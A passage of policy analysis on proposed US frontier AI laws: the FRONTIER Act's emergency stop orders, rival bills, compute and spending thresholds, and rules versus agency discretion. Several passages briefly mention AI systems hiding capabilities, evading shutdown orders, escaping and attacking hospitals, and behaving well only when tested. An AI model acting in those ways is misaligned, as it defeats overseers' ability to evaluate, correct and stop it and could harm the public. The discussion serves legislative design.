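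Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, with no public rulemaking. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. This one cited a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries but applied to foreigners from everywhere, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

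It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein calls the government's legal theory plausible, but points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

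LawAI, a legal research institute, says that using old powers this way, with no due process for the company, is a serious problem that Congress should fix. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Section 8, step by step

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would create such a process. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model in six steps:

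1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
2. The developer gets notice, a chance to respond and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the risk leaves no time for this.
3. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. It must describe the source of the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.
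4. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, must show the developer the information behind the order, and must demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it.
5. The Secretary may issue a final order, which needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days.
6. The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

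A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes first, so a developer can shorten the process slightly by asking for a hearing early. The table shows the latest possible dates, counted from the day the Secretary serves the provisional order.

| Event | Developer asks on day 10 | Developer asks on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing decision | Day 40 | Day 31 |
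| Provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it | Day 45 | Day 38 |
| Final order ends unless renewed | Day 135 | Day 128 |
| First renewal ends | Day 225 | Day 218 |

The Secretary must lift an order early if the developer meets its conditions or the risk is no longer imminent. A developer can also apply to have it lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

These orders could be much narrower than the June letter. The Secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or ways of accessing a model, or bar its use until certain safeguards were in place. If hacking was the worry in June, an order could have disabled Fable 5's cybersecurity functions and left the rest running. Section 8 also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid an order by making small changes and renaming the model.

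The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly worked with them to break it, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model's weights. Violations would carry heavy fines and possible prison terms. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints. This objection is strong for a model whose weights anyone can copy, but too pessimistic about one that runs on its developer's own servers, since Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within hours.

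The bill's deadlines could let a model go back into use even though its risk had not changed. If the hearing decision comes on day 40, the Secretary has five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the provisional order lapses, and the bill allows a second one only on materially different facts. The Secretary can no longer issue a final order either, because that requires a provisional order to be in force. Congress could prevent this by letting a court grant one short extension.

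Developers have a more serious complaint about judicial review, which is that no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would decide only whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful. But if the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without a final order, the developer could never challenge it on those grounds. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under section 8, the Secretary could have imposed the same shutdown and lifted it before the hearing decision was due.

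The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. If a developer accepted that the law was constitutional but believed the Secretary was punishing it for criticizing the administration, it would have to argue that its claim fit that wording. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, but four congressional committees would receive a copy within three days.

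Still, keeping courts out at first could prevent an irreversible mistake. If a judge wrongly lifted an order on the second day, the developer could publish the weights that evening, and no later ruling could bring them back. A wrongly imposed delay also does harm, through lost money and useful work, but the delay is temporary. This is a better argument for a short period without court review than for 45 days. Congress could let the court review any provisional order after two weeks and require it to defer to the Secretary on technical questions.

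The Secretary would never be required to use the power. IVOs would have to refer imminent catastrophic risks to the Secretary, but they would assess only about five companies. Incident reports from other frontier developers would go to the Under Secretary, who, as Parshall notes, would have no duty to pass them on.

### How imminent is "imminent"?

Every order under section 8 depends on the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of a catastrophe. Under these definitions, a present risk is enough, even if the catastrophe itself is not close.

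On this reading, the word "imminent" adds almost no restriction. A model that could help an attacker disable a power grid presents that risk from the day of its release until someone fixes the model. The bill sets no minimum probability. It also allows some models with catastrophic risks to stay in use, because an IVO may approve a model if its expected benefits are larger than the risk. Section 8 does not mention benefits, so the Secretary could stop a model that an IVO had just approved.

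Courts have read similar words this way. Federal hazardous waste law covers waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment", and in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996) the Supreme Court explained that the threat must exist now, though its effects may come later. A developer could reply with *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Court refused to apply a very broad definition of "chemical weapon" to a woman who had put chemicals on a rival's doorknob. The Court considered the ordinary meaning of the defined term, and "imminent" ordinarily means about to happen. It is hard to predict which argument would win, and a developer could not make either one in court until the Secretary had issued a final order.

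The Fable 5 dispute would have tested other parts of the definition. A few minor vulnerabilities like those Anthropic described would fall far short of the bill's damage threshold, while a working cyberweapon might reach it. Anthropic's main defense was that other public models could do the same thing, but the bill is unclear about whether that matters. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which favors Anthropic. But the exclusion for public information covers only information from "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival chatbot's answers don't count as public information. Section 8 would at least have required the Secretary to give a preliminary basis for the order in writing.

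There is a good argument for a low bar, because someone can copy a model's weights in hours, and an official who had to wait until an attack was under way would usually be too late. But a low bar turns an emergency power into a general power over any model with dangerous capabilities, and companies could not tell in advance which models officials might stop.

Mine safety law has a better definition. Federal inspectors can order miners out of an area in "imminent danger", which means a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can correct it. A version for AI would cover a catastrophe that could reasonably be expected before the government's slower remedies could prevent it. The July bill has few such remedies, so this definition would work best alongside the corrective orders in Trahan's November outline.

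### What the other bills would do

The FRONTIER Act's main competitors would use different powers, or use the same power on different evidence.

| Proposal | Main power | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Stop order | Secretary of Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Emergency power to stop a dangerous model | Federal government |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order to shut down or slow a model | Secretary of Homeland Security |
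| Senate draft | Power to block a release | Federal government |
| American AI Security Act | Mandatory testing before release | National Security Agency |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Mandatory testing before release | Department of Energy |

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, drafted the AI Kill Switch Act. Its possible triggers include a model hiding its capabilities or evading a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Most of these triggers require something to have already happened, which is easier to prove than a prediction. The trigger based on deaths would come too late for the first victims, but catching a model hiding its capabilities could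 give much earlier warning. The bill would also make developers build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Section 8 has no such requirement, and an order does little good if the developer cannot carry it out quickly.

The Senate draft could create either a licensing system or a power to stop models. If developers had to wait for a decision before releasing a model, it would be licensing in practice. If they could go ahead unless the government objected, it would be closer to section 8. In September, negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. If the government blocked a model, the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

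Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), developers would have to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release so that it could evaluate whether they would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Much of what President Trump's June executive order only invites companies to do would become mandatory. As Mills describes the bill, it requires an evaluation but not the NSA's approval.

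Similarly, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would not require a model to pass the Energy Department's tests before release. Biometric Update reported that the senators regard planning for extreme scenarios as a strength of the bill, while the White House has warned that heavy regulation could slow American companies competing with China.

Mandatory testing without a stop power could leave officials aware of a danger but without clear authority to block the model's release. If the NSA found that a model could disable a power grid and the developer planned to release it the next day, the agency could warn the company and alert other parts of the government. Officials would then probably try to stretch an old statute to cover the case, as Commerce did in June. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite gap, because it would let the Secretary stop a model but would not require a government laboratory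 to test it first.

### The argument for licensing

None of the bills in the table clearly requires a license for each release, though the Senate draft might. The argument for one has five premises:

1. A frontier model could cause harm that nobody can reverse.
2. An order issued after release would come too late to prevent some of that harm.
3. Developers cannot be trusted to judge the risk alone.
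4. The government can judge it well enough.
5. Requiring approval would prevent more harm than it caused.

The first two premises are most convincing for models with published weights, because no order can recall the copies. They are weaker for a model on the developer's servers, although a serious attack might need only a few hours of access. Release may also be too late to check a model. A license for release would not have covered the research prototype involved in OpenAI's July escape. A license to train would apply early enough, but the regulator would have to judge a model that did not yet exist.

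The third premise can hold even if developers are honest. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $50 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. Its shareholders would therefore expect to profit from the release, even though the expected loss to society is far larger than the company's gain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of this argument. Days before the June letter, he wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, as Rozenshtein reports.

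The fourth premise is the weakest. The government shut down Fable 5 over a technique that, on Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's own testing unit, later examined its safeguards from before and after the dispute and found them extraordinarily strong. Even if Sacks was right about the danger, developers and officials had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. Anthropic and several partners have begun drafting one, which scores a bypass on:

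- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others could find it.

A license based on such scores would be only as reliable as the tests that produced them, and a pass could make the public too confident. But weak tests also undermine the alternatives to licensing. A developer that decides for itself whether to release a model must rely on much the same science, and it has more reason to be optimistic about the results. Weak tests are therefore a better reason to avoid treating approval as proof of safety than to reject outside checks.

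Delay is the most obvious drawback under the fifth premise, and it can hurt safety too. The partners using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software lost access to it for two weeks in June. Anthropic argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since it doubts that anyone can build a model with safeguards nobody can bypass. A licensing law would have to set an acceptable level of risk, and a regulator that blamed itself for every dangerous release but not for delaying useful models would probably set that level too low.

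Licensing also tends to favor companies that already have lawyers, security staff and a relationship with the regulator. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that established companies could capture the process, so that only a few models get through. A high spending threshold would exempt startups, but not a well-funded developer that publishes its models' weights. Such a developer might face the hardest review because it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

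Political abuse may be the hardest problem to solve. When Commerce issued the June letter, the Pentagon was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models, along with protections against favoritism. An official with licensing power could hold a company back without sending a letter, by leaving its application unanswered while a competitor's was approved.

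Drug regulation offers one way to reduce that danger. Before a drug company tests a new drug on people, it sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. An AI law could likewise require developers to hand over a model 30 days before release and allow the release unless the Secretary issued an order blocking it and gave reasons. That would combine Gottheimer and Lawler's testing with section 8's stop power, and an official could no longer block a company by doing nothing. But an understaffed or uninterested agency would let every model through, so the safeguard would last only as long as someone paid for the testing and was willing to object.

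### The only permitted route

Section 8 would also make an emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to suspend, restrict or put conditions on a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such an action unless it expressly referred to section 8. A developer could ask the Washington court to block an unauthorized action without first going through the section 8 hearing.

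Without this clause, a future Secretary could ignore the hearings, deadlines and written findings and send another export-control letter. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual form of judicial review, so the Secretary would often find the older power more convenient. Parshall suspects that Congress is trying to use the clause to take back some control from the executive branch.

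Whether the clause applies depends on the government's reason for acting, and officials can choose which reason to give. If the June letter had said that Fable 5 could help someone attack a power grid, the clause would probably have blocked it. A letter with the same effect on the model might be lawful if it were about keeping American technology from foreign intelligence services. The clause does cover actions based "in whole or in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that the stated reason was a pretext. But the developer would have to prove that, and the government would probably claim that the evidence was classified.

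The Defense Production Act raises the same problem. Besides demanding information, the president can use it to direct materials, services and facilities toward national defense. A president might try to use that power to take computers away from a training run. The clause would prohibit this if the president's purpose was to stop a catastrophically dangerous model, but not if the military really needed the computers.

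The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure the government can apply on other grounds. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, 2–1, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills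 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Section 8 would not have prevented either designation, because the stated concern was the company's influence over a military supplier's product rather than an imminent catastrophe. It would also do little about informal pressure. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after the government asked it to, Axios reported. The clause is broad enough that such a request might count as an unauthorized action, but its remedy is to make the action unenforceable, which doesn't help much when a company has chosen to comply.

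The clause could also hinder the response to an emergency. If a model escaped and began attacking hospitals, the FBI might want to seize the servers running it, and the Pentagon might want to disable them. Both actions would restrict the model because of the danger it posed, so a developer could argue that only the Secretary of Commerce had the authority to take them. Parshall worries that agencies would have to work out their roles during the attack. Congress could add an exception for criminal investigations and for defense against an attack in progress, with a time limit to keep it from replacing the ordinary process.

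Drafters who tighten the trigger for emergency orders would also have to rewrite this clause, because both use the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk". If Congress narrowed the phrase to disasters expected within days, the Secretary would have less power under section 8, but other officials would be free to use export controls or the Defense Production Act against slower dangers. Congress could keep both limits by applying the clause to any catastrophic risk and the stop power only to an imminent one.

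## Rules fixed by Congress and discretion left to an agency

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Lawyers call this deadline a rule because its content is fixed before anyone acts, and anyone could check whether a developer had met it. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That phrase is a standard, which means someone has to work out exactly what it covers each time a case comes up.

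The choice between Congress and an agency as the decision-maker is separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. Congress can put either a rule or a standard in a statute, and an agency can put either in a regulation.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Congress writes it | A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk |
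| An agency writes it | Fine-tuning above a set amount of computing counts as a "substantial modification" | Monitoring must be "appropriate to the model's capabilities" |

The examples for Congress come from the bill, and those for an agency are invented. The bill would, however, have the Under Secretary write regulations on both subjects.

People often treat the two choices as one. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Parts of the bill would, but its main test of safety is a standard, and the Under Secretary would have to write many of the clear rules.

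Officials can also act without announcing a rule or standard. ARI (2026) complained in August that the administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases "based on unspecified criteria". The unexplained June letter about Fable 5 fits that description.

### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between rules and standards as a question of when to work out what the law requires. A rule requires that work once, in advance, while a standard requires officials and companies to repeat it each time they apply the standard.

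Let R and S be the costs of drafting the rule and the standard, and let r and s be the costs of applying each of them once. Over n applications the rule costs R + nr and the standard costs S + ns. The rule is cheaper if

n > (R − S) / (s − r).

A rule is worth writing instead of a standard if its total savings across all applications exceed its extra drafting cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule on testing AI models costs 40 units to draft and a standard costs 10, while each application costs 1 unit under the rule and 4 under the standard. The rule costs 30 units more to draft and saves 3 per application, so it breaks even after 10 applications. If the law covers six developers and each undergoes two assessments a year, there are 12 applications a year, and the rule breaks even within the first year.

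| How long the law stays useful | Applications | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6 | 46 | 34 |
| One year | 12 | 52 | 58 |
| Two years | 24 | 64 | 106 |

A rule recovers its cost if it lasts a year, but not if it becomes obsolete in six months. The one-year result slightly overstates the case for the rule, because a broadly worded standard may not need redrafting as often. If the agency had to write a new rule every year for ten years, the total cost would be 520 units, compared with 490 for a single standard. Each rule would have to last about 13 months for the rules to cost less than the standard.

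A speed limit applies to millions of drivers, so it is worth a legislature's effort to draft it carefully. A frontier AI law applies to a handful of companies, which makes standards more attractive than in most areas of law. But the choice between a rule and a standard varies by provision. A reporting deadline should be a rule because it is easy to write and rarely needs updating, whereas a detailed test for biological weapons knowledge is hard to write and might be useless within a year.

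The model includes only the costs of drafting and applying the law. It omits the harm done when an outdated rule stays in force, which is a reason to prefer standards, and the harm done when a regulator applies a standard badly, which is a reason to prefer rules. In a catastrophe, either harm could be much larger than the drafting costs.

### The 10²⁶ threshold

Most people in industry and government agree that the law should treat the most advanced AI systems as a separate category, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. They agree less on where the category begins. Caputo (2025) explains that computing power was a convenient threshold because regulators could track the resources companies used to train larger models, and the amount of training roughly predicted what a model could do. Caputo also warns that progress through training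 larger models may be ending, which would undermine rules based on computing power.

Congress has tried a computing threshold before. In 1997 it required exporters to notify the government before selling computers faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to some countries. Ordinary business machines soon passed that speed. The president could raise the threshold, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days, a period Congress later cut to 60. By 2002 the threshold was 190,000 million, and in 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the metric because it no longer described modern computers well.

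The FRONTIER Act seems designed to address this kind of problem. The Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice, and would have to consider an increase every two years. Raising the threshold would help if computing became so cheap that ordinary models exceeded it.

The Under Secretary could never lower the threshold, however, and better algorithms may make it too high. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If a capability takes C operations to train today and that number halves every h months, it will fall to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after h × log₂(C / 10²⁶) months. The table shows the results.

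| Operations needed today | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 12 months | 19 months | 33 months |
| 10²⁷ | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 10²⁸ | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, another developer could match Grok 4 while staying below the compute threshold by early 2027, probably before Congress passes a frontier AI law. These dates are rough, and the pace may now be faster, because Epoch's data ended in 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length.

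The newest models from the largest developers will probably stay above the computing threshold, because those companies keep using more computing. The gap would mainly affect developers a year or two behind them and the leaders' own small models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but was almost certainly too small to meet the 10²⁶ threshold in a California bill of that year. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's safety framework to cover its frontier models, which would not include a model like o1-mini.

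It is also unclear what to count. The bill includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder cases:

- One model generates the data used to train another.
- A training run fails, and the developer restarts it from an earlier point.
- A model continues to learn after its release.
- A frontier model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a smaller model.

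The bill does not settle these cases or clearly give the Under Secretary power to settle them. A developer that might be covered could therefore choose the answers that keep it outside the bill.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on which danger Congress cares about. If a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is as dangerous in 2029 as in 2026, the threshold should fall as such models get cheaper to train. If the main danger comes from new capabilities that nobody has learned to defend against, the threshold should rise as frontier models advance. The bill's criteria point toward the first view, since they require the Under Secretary to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". An Under Secretary following them might well conclude that the threshold was too high but would have no power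 to lower it.

Only Congress could then act, and it might take years. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The European Union gives its regulator more discretion. The AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission amend its thresholds to reflect better algorithms and hardware, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group. The Commission can also designate a model below a threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. The center wants Congress to go further and have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

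A capability test addresses the real concern more directly than a computing threshold, but it is a poor way to decide which developers the law covers. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, and a developer that would face new duties if it found a dangerous ability has a reason not to look. It would be safer to keep the computing threshold as the usual trigger and let the agency add individual models that it or someone else had already tested.

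### Triggers based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. Their paper's sample definition covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House science office.

The best argument for basing the trigger on a company's AI spending is that the list of companies at the frontier changes much more slowly than the technology, so the trigger would need fewer updates. A legislator can follow which firms spend billions on AI without understanding how they train their models. A high spending threshold would also exempt startups. And some dangers come from the company as a whole, regardless of the size of any particular model. For example, a foreign government might steal a training method,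 or an employee might sabotage the internal systems.

One objection is that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, and it would be fairly obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' spending to prevent this, and it ignores how a company treats an expense for accounting or tax purposes.

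A more serious objection is that a company could build a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. They think the largest companies would still need special rules in that case, and they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. This objection grows stronger every year because better algorithms reduce both the computing needed to train a model and the cost of training it.

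The sample definition also depends on the "foreseeable aim" of building models with abilities like those of a typical person. Companies would argue over that phrase, but probably less than over how to count a failed training run.

The FRONTIER Act uses both a computing test and a spending test, but it applies the computing test first. A company that spent $20 billion a year but trained only very efficient models, below 10²⁶ operations, would not be a frontier developer. Congress could fix this by covering any company that met either test. That would include less wealthy developers with very large models and rich developers with small but capable ones. It would still miss a cheap, efficient model from a small company, so the agency would also need the power to add individual models.

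### Applying the bill's risk standard

Once the law covers a developer, an IVO or an official has to decide whether the developer's safeguards meet the bill's test of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". That decision requires estimates of the model's benefits and of the size and probability of a possible catastrophe.

The probability of catastrophe is the hardest of these to estimate. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2.5 percent, so an expert who put the chance at 1 percent would approve it and one who put it at 5 percent would not. Too few comparable models have operated so far to settle the disagreement, and each new generation can do things the last one could not. As a rule of thumb, about 120 similar models would have to operate without a catastrophe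 before a statistician could be 95 percent confident that each had less than a 2.5 percent chance of causing one.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would give the government some useful evidence.

| Evidence | What it could help to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Which dangerous abilities a developer has found | The developer writes them |
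| Incident reports | How often controls fail | They depend on developers noticing |
| IVO reports and the material behind them | Whether safeguards survive a determined attack | Each IVO proposes its own methods |
| A technical assessment before a final emergency order | Whether a particular model is dangerous now | The Secretary must prepare one only after publishing methods for it |

The condition on the technical assessment creates a bad incentive, because a Secretary could avoid having to apply any methods by never publishing them. IVOs would also use different methods, so the same model might pass with one and fail with another.

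None of this evidence measures benefits. The main source for those would be the developer's own forecasts, and the bill doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only the improvement over models already on the market. A new model might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars under the first method and very little under the second.

Chemical regulation shows how this kind of test can fail. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict chemicals that presented an "unreasonable risk", but required it to weigh that risk against the costs of restriction. After ten years of work, the EPA banned most asbestos products. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because it found the agency's analysis of costs and alternatives inadequate. In 2016 Congress told the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable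 without considering costs, and to consider them only when choosing a remedy.

A broad standard has worked in aviation. Federal regulations require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration interprets in its guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can support such a number because they have long records of how parts fail. AI developers lack such records, so a precise probability in an AI regulation would give a false impression of accuracy.

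A better first step would be for the Under Secretary to set common tests. The bill would allow this because it mandates regulations on the minimum requirements for IVO assessments. The regulations could specify how long a team must spend trying to defeat a model's safeguards, or require a trial that compares how far people get with the model and with existing tools. Such tests would let an official compare developers and see whether a new model was worse than the last one, though they would not give the probability of a catastrophe.

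### Why legislators leave decisions to agencies

The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran argued in *Delegating Powers* (1999) that members of Congress weigh the trouble of writing detailed policy against the control they lose by leaving it to an agency. They examined 257 major laws and found that Congress gave agencies less discretion when the president came from the other party. John Huber and Charles Shipan found a similar pattern in state Medicaid laws, which were more detailed when legislatures disagreed with the governor and had the time and staff to write them. Morris Fiorina suggested that legislators delegate because they can take credit for a popular goal and let an agency take the blame for the costs.

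Both findings suggest that the new Democratic majorities will want a detailed law, since the Trump administration would be the first to carry it out. But Congress has few staff who understand frontier AI, and the president, who has to sign the bill, will prefer broad discretion. Detailed rules meant to restrain this administration would also restrain the next one, which Democrats might trust more.

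The case for discretion is that Congress does not yet know what to require. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and adding specific rules as good practice becomes clear. They base this on seven assumptions:

- The risks are changing quickly, and people understand them poorly.
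- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public's interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

They accept that anyone who rejects some of these has reason to prefer more rules. They also make exceptions now. For example, they think a law could already specify the categories of information developers must report.

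Specific rules can also be easy to cheat. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. An AI model might likewise behave well only when it detects a test, and if the law fixed the testing method, the model or its developer would have an unchanging test to game.

But principles need a regulator that is willing and able to enforce them. Schuett and colleagues therefore combine their principles with close oversight and urgent work to build the regulator's expertise. Congress might pass the principles but never fund the oversight and expertise, which would leave developers to interpret the principles for themselves. That is a concern because, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three of the top companies have weakened safety promises or found ways around them over the past two years.

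Air pollution law shows how long an agency can leave a broad power almost unused. In 1970 Congress told the EPA to identify hazardous air pollutants and set limits with "an ample margin of safety". Over the next twenty years the agency set limits for seven. Part of the problem was that many of these pollutants may have no completely safe level, so a strict reading of the standard could have closed whole industries. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants in the statute and told the EPA to base its first limits on what the cleanest plants were already achieving.

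The list made the agency's job clearer and inaction harder to defend. It also went out of date slowly, because chemicals that were toxic in 1990 are still toxic. A list of dangerous AI capabilities or approved safeguards would need far more frequent changes. Congress let the EPA add pollutants to the list, but the agency did not add one until 2022.

Statutory detail also gives fair notice. A developer about to spend billions of dollars on a training run needs to know which duties will apply to the result, and a standard such as "acceptable" gives it little guidance. An administration that disliked a fixed duty would have to persuade Congress to repeal it or openly decline to enforce it, whereas it could avoid using a discretionary power by announcing that it was still studying the matter.

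Congress could therefore write into statute the duties that an idle agency might neglect and that are unlikely to become outdated, such as reporting incidents, keeping records and giving assessors access. It could leave testing methods and safeguards to regulation. The FRONTIER Act mostly follows this division. The one large exception is the adequacy assessment, which does not begin until the Under Secretary licenses an IVO.

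### Deadlines and default rules

Congress can also give an agency discretion over a rule's content but not over whether to write it. The FRONTIER Act has three such requirements, each with a deadline of 180 days. The Under Secretary would have to issue regulations on:

- the minimum requirements for safety frameworks;
- the licensing and oversight of IVOs;
- which changes to a model or a framework are large enough to trigger new duties.

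Agencies miss deadlines like these more often than they meet them. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office examined 338 duties with deadlines under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments and found that the EPA had completed 256 of them late, 94 by more than two years. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required hundreds of new rules. By July 2013, 279 of its rulemaking deadlines had passed, and regulators had missed 172 of them, or 62 percent, according to the law firm Davis Polk. At that rate, the Under Secretary would finish about one of the three sets of rules on time.

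The comparison is imperfect because those agencies had far more rules to write, but they also had experienced staff, while the Under Secretary's office would be new. A deadline is useful even if the agency misses it, because outsiders can point to it when they complain and can sometimes sue. A federal court can order an agency to issue an overdue regulation, although it often just sets a new date. Someone affected has to bring the case, and AI developers would have little reason to demand their own regulation.

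A very short deadline can also produce a bad rule. If the Under Secretary rushed the comment period to meet the 180-day deadline, a court might strike down the regulation and the agency would have to start again.

Congress can deal with delay more directly by writing a default rule, which takes effect on a set date unless the agency has replaced it. In 1984, frustrated with the EPA's slow progress, Congress banned the burial of untreated hazardous waste, with different start dates for different types. The EPA could avoid each ban by first setting a treatment standard for that waste. Industry badly wanted those standards because a complete ban would have been much worse, and the EPA issued the last major set on time in May 1990. The 1990 air pollution amendments similarly required plants to apply for individual limits if the EPA was more than 18 months late with a limit for their industry.

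Under the FRONTIER Act's modest default, large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework a year after enactment, even if the Under Secretary had issued no minimum requirements. But a developer could write a weak framework and be content if the minimum requirements never came. A stricter default would make developers want the regulations finished. For example, until the regulations are ready, the statute could require large developers to get the Under Secretary's approval before weakening any safeguard in their published frameworks.

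A harsh default could punish developers for a delay they cannot control, such as when Congress has not funded the agency or the technical question is very hard. The default should be strict enough that developers want it replaced, but tolerable for several years.

### Powers that work in only one direction

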